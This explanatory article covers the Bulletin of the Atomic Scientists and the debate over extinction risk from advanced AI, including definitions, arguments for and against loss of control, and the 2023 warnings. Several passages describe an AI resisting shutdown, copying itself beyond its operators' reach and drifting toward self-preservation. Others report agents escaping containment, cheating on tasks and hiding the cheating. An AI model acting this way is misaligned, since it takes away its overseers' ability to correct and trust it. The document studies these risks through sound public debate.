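# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on extinction risk from advanced AI

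## The Bulletin, who speaks in it, and what counts as an existential threat

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a nonprofit American magazine and website about man-made dangers. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, founded it in 1945. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, an image of a clock on which midnight stands for catastrophe. Over the past decade, the Bulletin has also published arguments from both believers and skeptics about whether advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity.

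That argument is easy to misread because few of the people who write in the Bulletin speak for it, and its writers do not all mean the same thing by "existential threat."

### From newsletter to Clock

The founders had first tried to keep the bomb from being dropped on a city. In June 1945, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the physicist Leo Szilard, the Nobel laureate James Franck and several colleagues urged the US secretary of war to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited area instead. Nearly 70 project employees then signed a petition against using it. Both efforts failed, and by September, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the scientists had formed the Bulletin to explain to the public what they had built. (The Bulletin's own short history gives top billing to Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer.)

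The Bulletin began as a mimeographed newsletter. When it became a magazine in 1947, the painter Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock for the cover and set its hands at seven minutes to midnight, partly because that looked good to her. Two years later, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the founding editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the minute hand, making the clock a gauge of danger. He decided the time until his death in 1973.

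Rabinowitch expected the bomb to be only the first of "many dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science." Kennette Benedict, who became executive director in 2005, drew on that history when she expanded the Clock's scope in 2007 to include climate change and other technologies. Some board members and the *Chicago Tribune* thought this would dilute the message, she recalls in Mecklin (2025), *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, a conversation with John Mecklin, then the editor in chief.

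When Mecklin arrived in 2011, the Bulletin had three coverage areas: nuclear, climate and biosecurity. The third became "disruptive technologies," which gave Mecklin, who had been going to evening talks at an AI institute since about 2006, an opening to bring in AI. The menu on the Bulletin's *What's new at the Bulletin* page now lists biosecurity separately again, while its *About us* page still lists three areas. Both schemes put AI under disruptive technologies. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), a chapter of that year's Clock statement, covers AI alongside missile defense, military satellites and cuts to American research budgets, so an article filed under that heading need not be about extinction.

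AI was also a small part of the Bulletin's focus for a long time. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023) recounts that in 2020 Mecklin put that focus at about 40 percent nuclear and 40 percent climate, which left at most a fifth for every other technology. In December 2025 Mecklin described a year-long AI project, including major investigative reporting, with significant funding from the Future of Life Institute. The institute organized the pause letter of March 2023, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so it has a side in the dispute. Readers should know this, though it does not show that the money shapes the stories.

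### Three voices

Most of the strongest claims about AI and extinction in the Bulletin come from outside contributors. For example, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), by Émile P. Torres, a writer on existential risk, attacked an article in *Skeptic* magazine by its founder, Michael Shermer, who had argued that AI is not an existential threat. The essay expresses Torres's view, and its publication shows only that the Bulletin judged it worth printing. That judgment involves less vetting than the magazine's name might suggest. According to the publisher's *Journal overview*, the Bulletin has no formal peer review; the editor appraises each manuscript, and members of an expert network assess the unsolicited ones that pass. Under *The Bulletin's publishing contract and terms* (2023), authors license their work to the Bulletin, with exclusive rights to publish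 it first, but this does not make their opinions the Bulletin's policy.

Staff journalists are the second group who speak in the Bulletin. When AI leaders warned of extinction in 2023, Sara Goudarzi reported the warning for the Bulletin and quoted critics who thought it distracted from harms already under way. The interviewer from the *Columbia Journalism Review* thought the article sounded skeptical and asked what the newsroom thought. Mecklin answered that Goudarzi had reported the warning and the differing views of it, and that staff and contributors had always disagreed with one another. When the Bulletin publishes a staff article, it vouches for the facts and quotations but doesn't say how likely it thinks extinction is.

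The nearest thing to an official position comes from the Science and Security Board, the panel of experts that sets the Doomsday Clock each year. Benedict created it in 2008 by splitting the old board in two. The panel also advises on editorial content, while the other half of the old board took over money and communications. The panel now has 18 members, meets twice a year, and consults a Board of Sponsors that included nine Nobel laureates at the time of the Bulletin's *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025) and eight a year later. Its annual statement is written as "we" and can commit the Bulletin to a time on the Clock and to the reasons given for it.

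The Bulletin's board has been cautious about extinction from AI in its Doomsday Clock statements. In the *2024 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2024), the board noted that some respected experts feared existential risk from further advances, called the point "highly contested," and set out the opposing view without choosing between them. The *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) lists nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and "the potential threat of artificial intelligence," using the word "potential" only for AI. No board statement supports the claim that the Bulletin believes AI will wipe us out or the claim that it dismisses the idea.

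Some statements fall between these voices. In May 2023 the Bulletin's chief executive coauthored a *Newsweek* article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century." Daniel Holz, the astrophysicist who chairs the Science and Security Board, gives interviews. Such remarks are good evidence of what senior people think, but they are not decisions of the board. According to Mecklin, the board's members have discussed their field's disagreements about advanced AI among themselves.

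### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. A system that could audit a company's books, plan a chemistry experiment and learn an unfamiliar trade would qualify, but even an excellent chess program would not if it could only play chess.

Superintelligence goes further, to an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. It would outdo the best physicists at physics and the best negotiators at negotiation. A person takes more than eight years on average to earn a PhD, but Torres calculates that a computer-simulated human brain could do it in under five minutes, which implies thinking more than 800,000 times as fast. Speed is only part of the idea, because a system could think quickly without thinking well.

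People often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. In 2023, Mecklin described AGI as "the machine superintelligence that might pose an existential threat to humanity." Treating the terms as synonyms can obscure the position of someone who expects AGI within a few years but doubts that superintelligence will follow from it.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Torres's example is a self-driving car told only to reach the airport as fast as possible. The passenger arrives covered in vomit, possibly with the police close behind. The car works properly, but the instruction left out most of what the passenger cared about, such as not running anyone over.

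Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system that manages a power grid could copy itself onto machines its operators cannot reach, so that switching off the original would not stop it. A misaligned system can still be under control. Torres's car is misaligned, but if its brake pedal works, the passenger can stop it. Those who fear extinction from AI generally have in mind a system that is misaligned, beyond control and very capable.

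A threat multiplier makes other dangers more likely or harder to deal with. The board's 2024 statement describes AI this way, because AI could produce so much false and distorted information that the world fails to cope with nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The board added that wiring ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button would create an existential threat, but that the threat would come from the nuclear weapons. A multiplier can therefore be very dangerous even if it couldn't end the world by itself. In 2026 the board used a similar term, "threat accelerant," for the spread of autocracy, and said that autocracy is not itself an existential threat.

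A "doomer", a term that turns up constantly, is someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity. The label is often unfriendly, and it doesn't specify which kind of destruction the person expects.

### How bad is "existential"?

The strictest standard in this debate is extinction, which taken literally means that nobody is left, and it comes from outside the Bulletin. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a 22-word sentence asking the world to give "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers of what is now usually known as the extinction statement included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

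Torres's 2017 essay defines an existential threat slightly more broadly, as "anything that could cause human extinction or the irreversible decline of civilization." Under this definition, a threat can count even if people would survive it, as long as civilization would never recover.

The Clock's standard is lower still, though readers have to piece it together from several statements. The University of Chicago quotes the Bulletin as saying that each of its major threats could "destroy civilization and render the Earth largely uninhabitable by human beings," where "largely" allows for survivors. In the same explainer, Holz warns of "civilization-threatening outcomes," and the 2026 statement calls the Clock an indicator of the world's vulnerability to "global catastrophe." Both phrases could describe events that some people survive.

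Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, put it differently in 2020. She told the University of Chicago's podcast *Big Brains* that midnight was easy to define when it meant a nuclear exchange but much harder to define for climate change, where the damage arrives over decades. The entertainment site LADbible quotes her describing midnight as an event "that's wiped out humanity," which is the strict standard again. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site with many writers on catastrophic risk, the Bulletin does not seem to define "destroying the world" precisely, and that looks right. The end of civilization is the best-supported interpretation of midnight, but it is still an interpretation, and Holz said on a Lawfare podcast that what counts as an existential risk "depends a lot on whom you ask."

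A collapse that killed nine people in ten would leave about 800 million of some eight billion alive, roughly the world's population in the middle of the eighteenth century. By the strict standard, this would be the worst event in history but not an existential catastrophe. By the Clock's standard, it would be one if governments, trade and medicine failed too. Torres's definition couldn't be applied at the time, because it depends on whether the survivors' descendants rebuild, which nobody alive then could know.

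Mecklin raises a different kind of case when he mentions the fear that a superintelligence might "turn us all into pets or kill us all." The first outcome would not require anyone to die.

| Outcome | Extinction statement | Torres | The Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A tenth survive and never rebuild | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| A tenth survive and rebuild over some centuries | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
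| Everyone survives as a superintelligence's pets | Does not count | Probably counts | Unclear |

These different definitions can lead people to disagree even when they expect the same future. Suppose three people all think AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone over the coming century, a 2 percent chance of causing a permanent collapse, and a 7 percent chance of causing a collapse from which humanity recovers (the figures are invented). If asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe, the one who means extinction answers 1 percent. The one who follows Torres adds the permanent collapse and answers 3 percent, and the one who thinks in the Clock's terms also adds the recoverable collapse and answers 10 percent. The first may well call the third an alarmist, and the third may find the first complacent.

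Conversely, two people can both call AI an existential threat but agree on little else. One may imagine a superintelligence killing everyone, while the other imagines a faulty warning system starting a nuclear war that leaves hundreds of millions alive.

Other disputes remain whichever standard for "existential" is used. Shermer held that a machine without emotions would have no motive to harm us, and Torres replied that a badly chosen goal and the power to pursue it are enough for a system to do harm. A fair test is to drop the word "existential" and ask each side how many people it expects to be alive afterward and whether they could rebuild. If their answers or reasons still differ, the disagreement is real.

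The Clock cannot supply such a number because its setting, 85 seconds to midnight since January 2026, is not a probability. "It's a judgment," Bronson said of the 2020 move. No computer calculates the time. The board asks whether humanity is safer than last year and which setting best conveys its message. The EA Forum entry describes the scale as ordinal, meaning that it ranks years as more or less dangerous but doesn't measure how much more.

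### The pieces discussed, by date and voice

- October 24, 2017: Torres on superintelligence. Outside contributor.
- May 2023: "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century," in *Newsweek*. The Bulletin's chief executive and a coauthor, writing elsewhere.
- May 30, 2023: the extinction statement. Center for AI Safety, independent of the Bulletin.
- Within days of May 30, 2023: Goudarzi's report on that statement. Staff journalist.
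- January 23, 2024: the 2024 Clock statement. Science and Security Board.
- January 28, 2025: the 2025 Clock statement. Science and Security Board.
- December 10, 2025: Mecklin's conversation with Benedict. Staff journalist and former executive director.
- January 27, 2026: the 2026 Clock statement, with its chapter on disruptive technologies. Science and Security Board.

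## Whether advanced AI could escape human control

Most arguments that AI could cause extinction depend on loss of control, because people who could still stop a dangerous system presumably would. Two years before Torres's essay, the Bulletin published *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (Geist, 2015), a review of *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Edward Moore Geist, a historian who was then a nuclear security fellow at Stanford, argued at length that no machine was likely to become powerful enough to escape human control.

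Bostrom thought a machine of human-level intelligence could probably improve itself enough to far surpass people within "minutes, hours, or days." It could then foresee any attempt to unplug it. It would keep whatever goal it started with, so a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible might turn the whole Earth into paperclips. Bostrom regarded restrictions on such a machine as a stopgap at best. He put more hope in giving it human-friendly goals beforehand, and warned that we would probably get only one chance.

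Geist called this "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist."

### Geist's reasons for doubt

Much of Geist's case is historical. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, announced that thinking machines already existed. He and Allen Newell were then building the General Problem Solver, a program that repeatedly reduced the difference between the current state of a problem and the goal. It could solve any completely specified puzzle, but most real problems are hard because nobody has specified them that fully. Simon and Newell also tried to make the program improve itself. By the 1970s, researchers had concluded that knowledge mattered much more than clever methods of inference. If they were right, a machine cannot become superintelligent just by improving its own reasoning.

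Geist's other main example is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own concepts, including its rules for discovering new rules. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national war-game tournament in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet. Experienced players laughed at EURISKO's fleet and then lost to it. The organizers changed the rules, and the program won again the next year with a different strategy. But most of its ideas were stupid, and Lenat had to weed them out. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win. EURISKO's changes to itself also tended to damage it, and Lenat eventually limited them.

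By the end of the 1980s, researchers had shown mathematically that answering even a simple query from a store of knowledge could take exponentially long in the worst case. If each added fact doubles the time needed, a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more facts in the same time, because 20 doublings multiply the work by about a million. Geist concluded that extra computing power and data will always bring diminishing returns. He thought this would probably prevent the sudden arrival of an unstoppable superintelligence, but not the creation of human-level AI.

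The mathematical limits apply to people too, and Geist says this is why we rely on fallible rules of thumb. A machine with better rules of thumb could outthink us without solving the worst cases. The limits rule out a perfect reasoner, but we can't infer from them how far above human level a machine could get.

Geist also doubted that a self-improving machine would keep its goals. To solve hard problems, it would have to invent new concepts and restate its goals in those terms, and no method can guarantee that a restated goal means the same as the original. He expected goals to change quickly, probably toward some machine version of survival and reproduction. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's remedy, but it is not reassuring, because a capable machine that has drifted toward preserving itself is much of what people fear about losing control. Geist's reason for reassurance is his other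 claim, that no machine is likely to become powerful enough to be unstoppable.

He worried about the AI of the near future. He pointed to the Pentagon's plans for drones that hunt submarines, which could upset the nuclear balance because countries count on hidden submarines to survive a first strike. AI could threaten our survival, he wrote, merely by making familiar weapons "faster, cheaper, and more deadly." Eleven years later, Slovic and Lin (2026) made a related case in the Bulletin. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they warn that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

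Geist wanted money spent on addressing existing dangers rather than on Bostrom's kind of safety research. But Baum (2016), another Bulletin contributor, argued that society could and should tackle both superintelligence and the harms of present-day AI.

### Torres's premises and the objections to them

Torres, who later turned against longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority), was answering Michael Shermer rather than Geist. The 2017 essay rests on five premises:

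1. Intelligence gives power.
2. A superintelligence's goals need not match ours.
3. It needs no malice or feelings to do harm.
4. Human values are complex, and getting them nearly right may not be enough.
5. Self-improvement could be fast.

**Intelligence gives power.** Torres compares humanity to an ant colony on land where people want to build houses. The builders have bulldozers and a different plan for the land, so they could destroy the colony without hating the ants. A superintelligence could act without a robot body, through any electronic device within its reach, from laboratory equipment to satellites.

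The analogy leaves out the many generations of work and the large amount of metal it took to make bulldozers. Geist made a similar point about one of Bostrom's scenarios, in which a machine works out how proteins fold, persuades a gullible person to mix some mail-order proteins, and ends up with tiny factories all over the globe. Geist replied that genius cannot replace experiments and "countless intermediate failures." Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins, which Geist might not have expected, but it learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades working out. Intelligence probably gives a system power, but how much depends on what the system can reach and how long it has.

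**Goals need not match ours.** The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts much of this premise but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself." He attributes the wish to dominate to natural selection in a particular primate and sees no reason to expect it in a machine. He accuses those who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto it. Shermer quoted the passage with approval.

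Torres replied that serious experts worry that a system with an ordinary goal will harm everything the goal leaves out, not that machines will act like alpha males. Pinker had already answered that it was bizarre to suppose engineers would leave out safeguards, since they build them into table saws and cars without any new moral philosophy. He also expected "plenty of time" to test each step. So he and Torres disagree more about whether safeguards will work than about what goals machines will have.

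**An AI could be dangerous without malice or feelings.** Shermer, borrowing from the science writer Michael Chorost, argued that an AI without feelings could not want anything, let alone fight off human resistance. Torres replies that a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against the throttle can wreck a city without feeling anything. A heat-seeking missile also pursues its target without emotion. Torres has the stronger argument, but Shermer had understood more than the reply suggests. The opening of his *Skeptic* article, available on Pocketmags as *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, describes an AI that is amoral rather than evil and destroys us inadvertently.

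In a 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Shermer quoted the Google executive Eric Schmidt, who asked whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous computer and turn it off. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* argues that a superintelligence would have thought of the off switch and taken steps against it, even without a wish to stay alive. It would have a reason to do so because a machine that is off cannot finish its task. Resisting shutdown takes foresight about people and the means to act on it. The bulldozer lacks that foresight, so it won't stop anyone from removing the shoe.

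Torres concludes that we may have to get a superintelligence's values entirely right. Someone who dials nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90 percent similar to the one they wanted. Torres notes that philosophers have argued about values for more than 2,500 years without agreeing, and that every simple instruction leaves something out.

This is the weakest of the five premises as the essay argues it. Torres gives no evidence that values are like a phone number, which fails if any digit is wrong. Many other things tolerate small errors, such as a soup with 10 percent too much salt. Neighbors mostly manage to live side by side even though their values differ by more than a little. Torres could fairly answer that no neighbor has the power of a superintelligence, which would make small differences matter more. Whether "nearly right" is good enough probably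 depends on which part is missing. It would not be if the system shared all our values except human survival.

**Self-improvement could be fast.** Unlike cars, AI systems can help design better versions of their own technology. If each version builds a more capable successor, this could lead to an "intelligence explosion," in which ability rises exponentially. This is the only premise about timing. If it is false, a superintelligence could be just as dangerous, but people would have longer to prepare.

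Shermer expected progress to be gradual, with time to add checks at every stage. Pinker wrote in 2015 that progress was "hype-defyingly slow" and that human-level AI had always been 15 to 25 years away. Torres answered that we can learn little from the record of other technologies about one that can improve itself, but admitted that nobody knows how likely an intelligence explosion is.

Shermer's broader objection was that catastrophe requires a long series of conditions, all of which must hold. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five: we build human-level AI, it comes to understand itself fully, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts consuming resources, and we fail to shut it down. If each condition has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent. The number of conditions alone therefore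 does not show that the danger is small, and even 3 percent would be alarming if the outcome were extinction.

### A PhD in under five minutes

Torres writes that a simulated brain could complete a PhD in five minutes but doesn't show the calculation. The result matches a calculation Shermer quotes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argued that physics would allow a brain that ran a million times as fast as ours. Such a brain would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, so an eight-year PhD would take a little over four minutes.

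The arithmetic is correct, but "physically possible" means only that no law of nature forbids it, and a PhD often includes work that faster thinking would not speed up. If a biology student spends six of the eight years reading, planning and writing, and two waiting for plants to grow, a simulated student thinking a million times faster would finish the first part in about three minutes but still have to wait two years for the plants. The simulated student would therefore earn the degree only four times faster.

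A doctorate in pure mathematics might have no such wait. The example's support for a fast intelligence explosion therefore depends on which kind of PhD AI research resembles. Much AI research happens on computers, which helps Torres's case, but researchers also have to train and test new systems, which takes computing power and time.

### Why a race would make it worse

Pinker's trust in safeguards assumes that engineers will take the time to build them. But an arms race to build AGI "would almost certainly compromise safety precautions," Torres (2019) argues in *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence*. Torres calls such a race "profoundly foolish" and warns that if nobody has solved the problem of control before the first AGI exists, the default outcome could be the annihilation of humanity, including whoever won the race.

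The argument may not persuade the people it is aimed at. A government that shares Geist's view of superintelligence would see an ordinary contest and fear coming second, so it would race. Its rivals might then feel forced to race too, even if they agreed with Torres.

### Bengio changes his mind

Yoshua Bengio had joined those worried about the risk from advanced AI by October 2023, when Susan D'Agostino interviewed him for the Bulletin. Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. The interview, *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio*, covers taboos among AI researchers and why leading ones may disagree about the risk.

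Earlier that year, Bengio had described how his view of AI risk changed in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of AI. He understood the argument but continued his work because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then showed further progress in reasoning, probably without any fundamental change in design. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence, and signed the pause letter.

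He had also come to expect that human-level AI would soon lead to superhuman AI, for a reason he credits to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him. People pass on knowledge by talking, at about 39 bits per second. Computers can copy what they have learned directly to one another, and an ordinary gigabit connection is about 25 million times as fast. This would give machines an advantage over us even if their basic principles of thought were no better than ours.

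Bengio's essay suggests how a taboo could hold without anyone enforcing it. Researchers who have built their careers and identities on doing good find it painful to think that they may be contributing to a catastrophe, so they brush the thought aside, as Bengio himself had done. But explaining the psychology behind a view doesn't show that the view is wrong. Bengio also says that his own side has biases.

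He also thinks researchers mean different things by caution. In 1939, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard, who later helped found the Bulletin, thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. Fermi's standard suits a scientist deciding what to believe, and Szilard's suits someone deciding what to do. Two experts could agree on the odds of losing control of AI and still disagree about whether caution means playing down the risk or preparing for it.

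Bengio told D'Agostino that regulation could make catastrophe less likely, postpone it or reduce its scale, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*. The interview's headline also includes a call for a "humanity defense organization." He seems to have developed this idea in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), published in the *Journal of Democracy* the same month. Bengio describes it in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* as a plan B in case regulation fails. Nonprofit labs in several countries would work together on defenses against rogue AI, under international and democratic oversight. Having several labs would avoid a single point of failure and keep power from concentrating. But the labs would presumably have to build very capable AI themselves, and would then face the same problem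 of controlling it.

### The evidence so far

When Geist, Pinker, Shermer and Torres wrote, they had little evidence beyond history and analogy. There is now evidence on some of the premises, and it counts most against the claim that progress is slow. Bengio recounts that by 2023 the best AI systems had largely mastered language, which he and many others had not expected at all.

Because of that progress, the claim in Geist's 2015 review that neural networks had yet to reason in the way EURISKO did is also outdated. The progress doesn't affect his worst-case mathematics, and it came over years, whereas Bostrom imagined a leap within minutes, hours or days.

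Torres's fifth premise, fast self-improvement, is harder to judge. Even if AI took over a large share of AI research, the gain in speed could be modest because, as with the plants, the slow part would limit the overall pace. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the laboratory would work only about 1.33 times as fast.

Reported cases now support the premises about goals and malice. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said in September 2026 that AI agents from leading companies had recently acted against instructions. He said they had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. The details call for some caution because they come from a speech urging governments to act, not an incident report. Agents could do all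 this without ill will if they had a task and too little regard for everything else, much like Torres's car on the way to the airport. Hiding the cheating also requires some foresight about people, which a bulldozer lacks. The incidents count against Pinker's confidence in safeguards, since the agents got past theirs.

They offer much less support for the first premise, that superior intelligence brings overwhelming power, and don't settle whether an AI with nearly right values would be fatal. None of this evidence shows a superintelligence escaping control.

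In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) calls recent security incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. In the Security Council speech two weeks later, Bengio said the companies building the most powerful AI admit that it poses catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions."

In January, Bengio had sounded more hopeful, telling Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks and had raised his optimism "by a big margin." LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build trustworthy AI, has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). His optimism is compatible with his warnings, because a solution helps only if the companies building the most powerful systems adopt it. Bengio told the Security Council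 that those companies say they are locked in a race.

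## The 2023 warnings and the critics of doomers and longtermism

The race between AI companies was already a central complaint of the pause letter in March 2023. On May 30, the day the extinction statement was released, Sara Goudarzi published a short article in the Bulletin that mentioned both the letter and the statement. She wrote mainly about whether to trust the people who said AI might end humanity, and less about whether it could. Much of the criticism of "doomers" has the same focus.

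### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable six-month pause in training that included every key developer, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and other AI research could continue. The letter's concerns extended beyond extinction to propaganda and lost jobs, the subjects of two of its four central questions. The other two were about machines that might replace us and the loss of control of civilization.

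The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It has 31,810 signatures, though the early list included some false names added maliciously. Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak signed. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, also signed, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). Her signature did not commit the Science and Security Board to anything.

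The extinction statement did not propose any particular measure. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told *The New York Times* that a list of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. A chief executive could therefore sign the statement and keep training larger models, which would not have complied with the pause letter. More than 350 people signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that no leader of Meta had signed. The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war also has critics.

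### Goudarzi's article

Goudarzi (2023) mentions the pause letter in one sentence, then divides worries about AI into "obvious effects," such as misinformation and bias, and "science fictionish possibilities," such as systems that develop humanlike abilities and use them for malign ends. The second description is easier to dismiss than Torres's 2017 argument, which doesn't require the AI to be malicious. The fact that an idea is familiar from films also doesn't make it unlikely.

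Goudarzi's next point, a stronger one, is that AI is not a tsunami, so if its makers are frightened, maybe they should put on the brakes. The pause letter had asked for something close to this. The usual answer is that no lab can stop the race by leaving it. Suppose, with invented figures, that two labs put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent if both continue and 9 percent if only one does. A lab that stops alone gives up its business to reduce the risk by one percentage point, while stopping together removes all 10. Each lab could therefore sincerely want a joint pause and still carry on without one. The Future of Life Institute thought the labs were in roughly this position and hoped that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to continue.

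Bengio adds in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that people may not realize a system is unsafe, or may take the risk anyway. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

In 2019, Pinker had already given the same advice as Goudarzi: "don't build one." Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the pause letter was an attempt to act on that principle. They think stopping before a superintelligence exists is more promising than switching one off afterward. So the critics and the signers agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Competition explains why a lab that fears AI keeps developing it, but it would not excuse a lab that also fought binding rules that would let everyone stop.

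Goudarzi also suggests that the loudest voices may not be the ones describing the technology's current abilities most clearly. That may well have been true of some executives. But the signers were warning mainly about future systems, and someone can exaggerate what today's AI can do and still be right about how it will develop. Not all of the signers had a commercial interest in AI, either. Hinton had just left Google, in part to be free to criticize the industry, and Bengio counts more than 100 professors among those who signed the extinction statement.

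Goudarzi wrote that large language models "aren't very good at innovating" because they predict text from patterns without understanding it. This claim has held up worse than any other in the article, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made it outdated. In May 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model found something that mathematicians had missed for 80 years, whether or not it understands mathematics. Goudarzi's warning that text can sound authoritative and still be false remains good advice.

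### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The article's most influential criticism comes from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. In a tweet that Goudarzi quotes, Bender accused "AI bros" of screaming about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy, bias and a polluted information supply. Bender and Alex Hanna made a fuller case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which lists wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination.

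The tweet claims that people in the industry talk about extinction in order to distract, and it implies that the distraction works. Their motive is hard to test from outside, so most of the evidence is about the effect.

The charge doesn't fit the pause letter well, because the first paper the letter cites as evidence of AI's risks is one that Bender coauthored about the dangers of large language models. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Hendrycks as saying it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. Bengio compares the choice to climate change, where nobody ignores future sea-level rise just because droughts have already begun. He thinks audits, testing and oversight would help with both present and future harms, and that the publicity about extinction had done more to speed up regulation than any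 earlier effort.

The comparison is only partly right, because cutting emissions reduces both droughts and sea-level rise, while some work on AI helps with only one problem. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data, which might do little to prevent a loss of control. Money spent on that cleaning is not available for preventing a loss of control.

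The best direct test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

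The headlines about existential risk did raise people's opinion of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction charge predicts that they would also lower concern about immediate harms. The changes in that concern, compared with the control group, were mixed:

| Question about immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
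| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant | Up 0.07, not significant |
| How serious would they be? (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means that the change could easily be due to chance, given how many things the researchers tested. Only the drop of 0.42 fits the distraction charge, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not reappear in the larger repeat. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

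This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or deepfakes. But the participants read only a few headlines once, and years of such coverage could have a different effect. They could also rate every danger as serious, whereas a legislature with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

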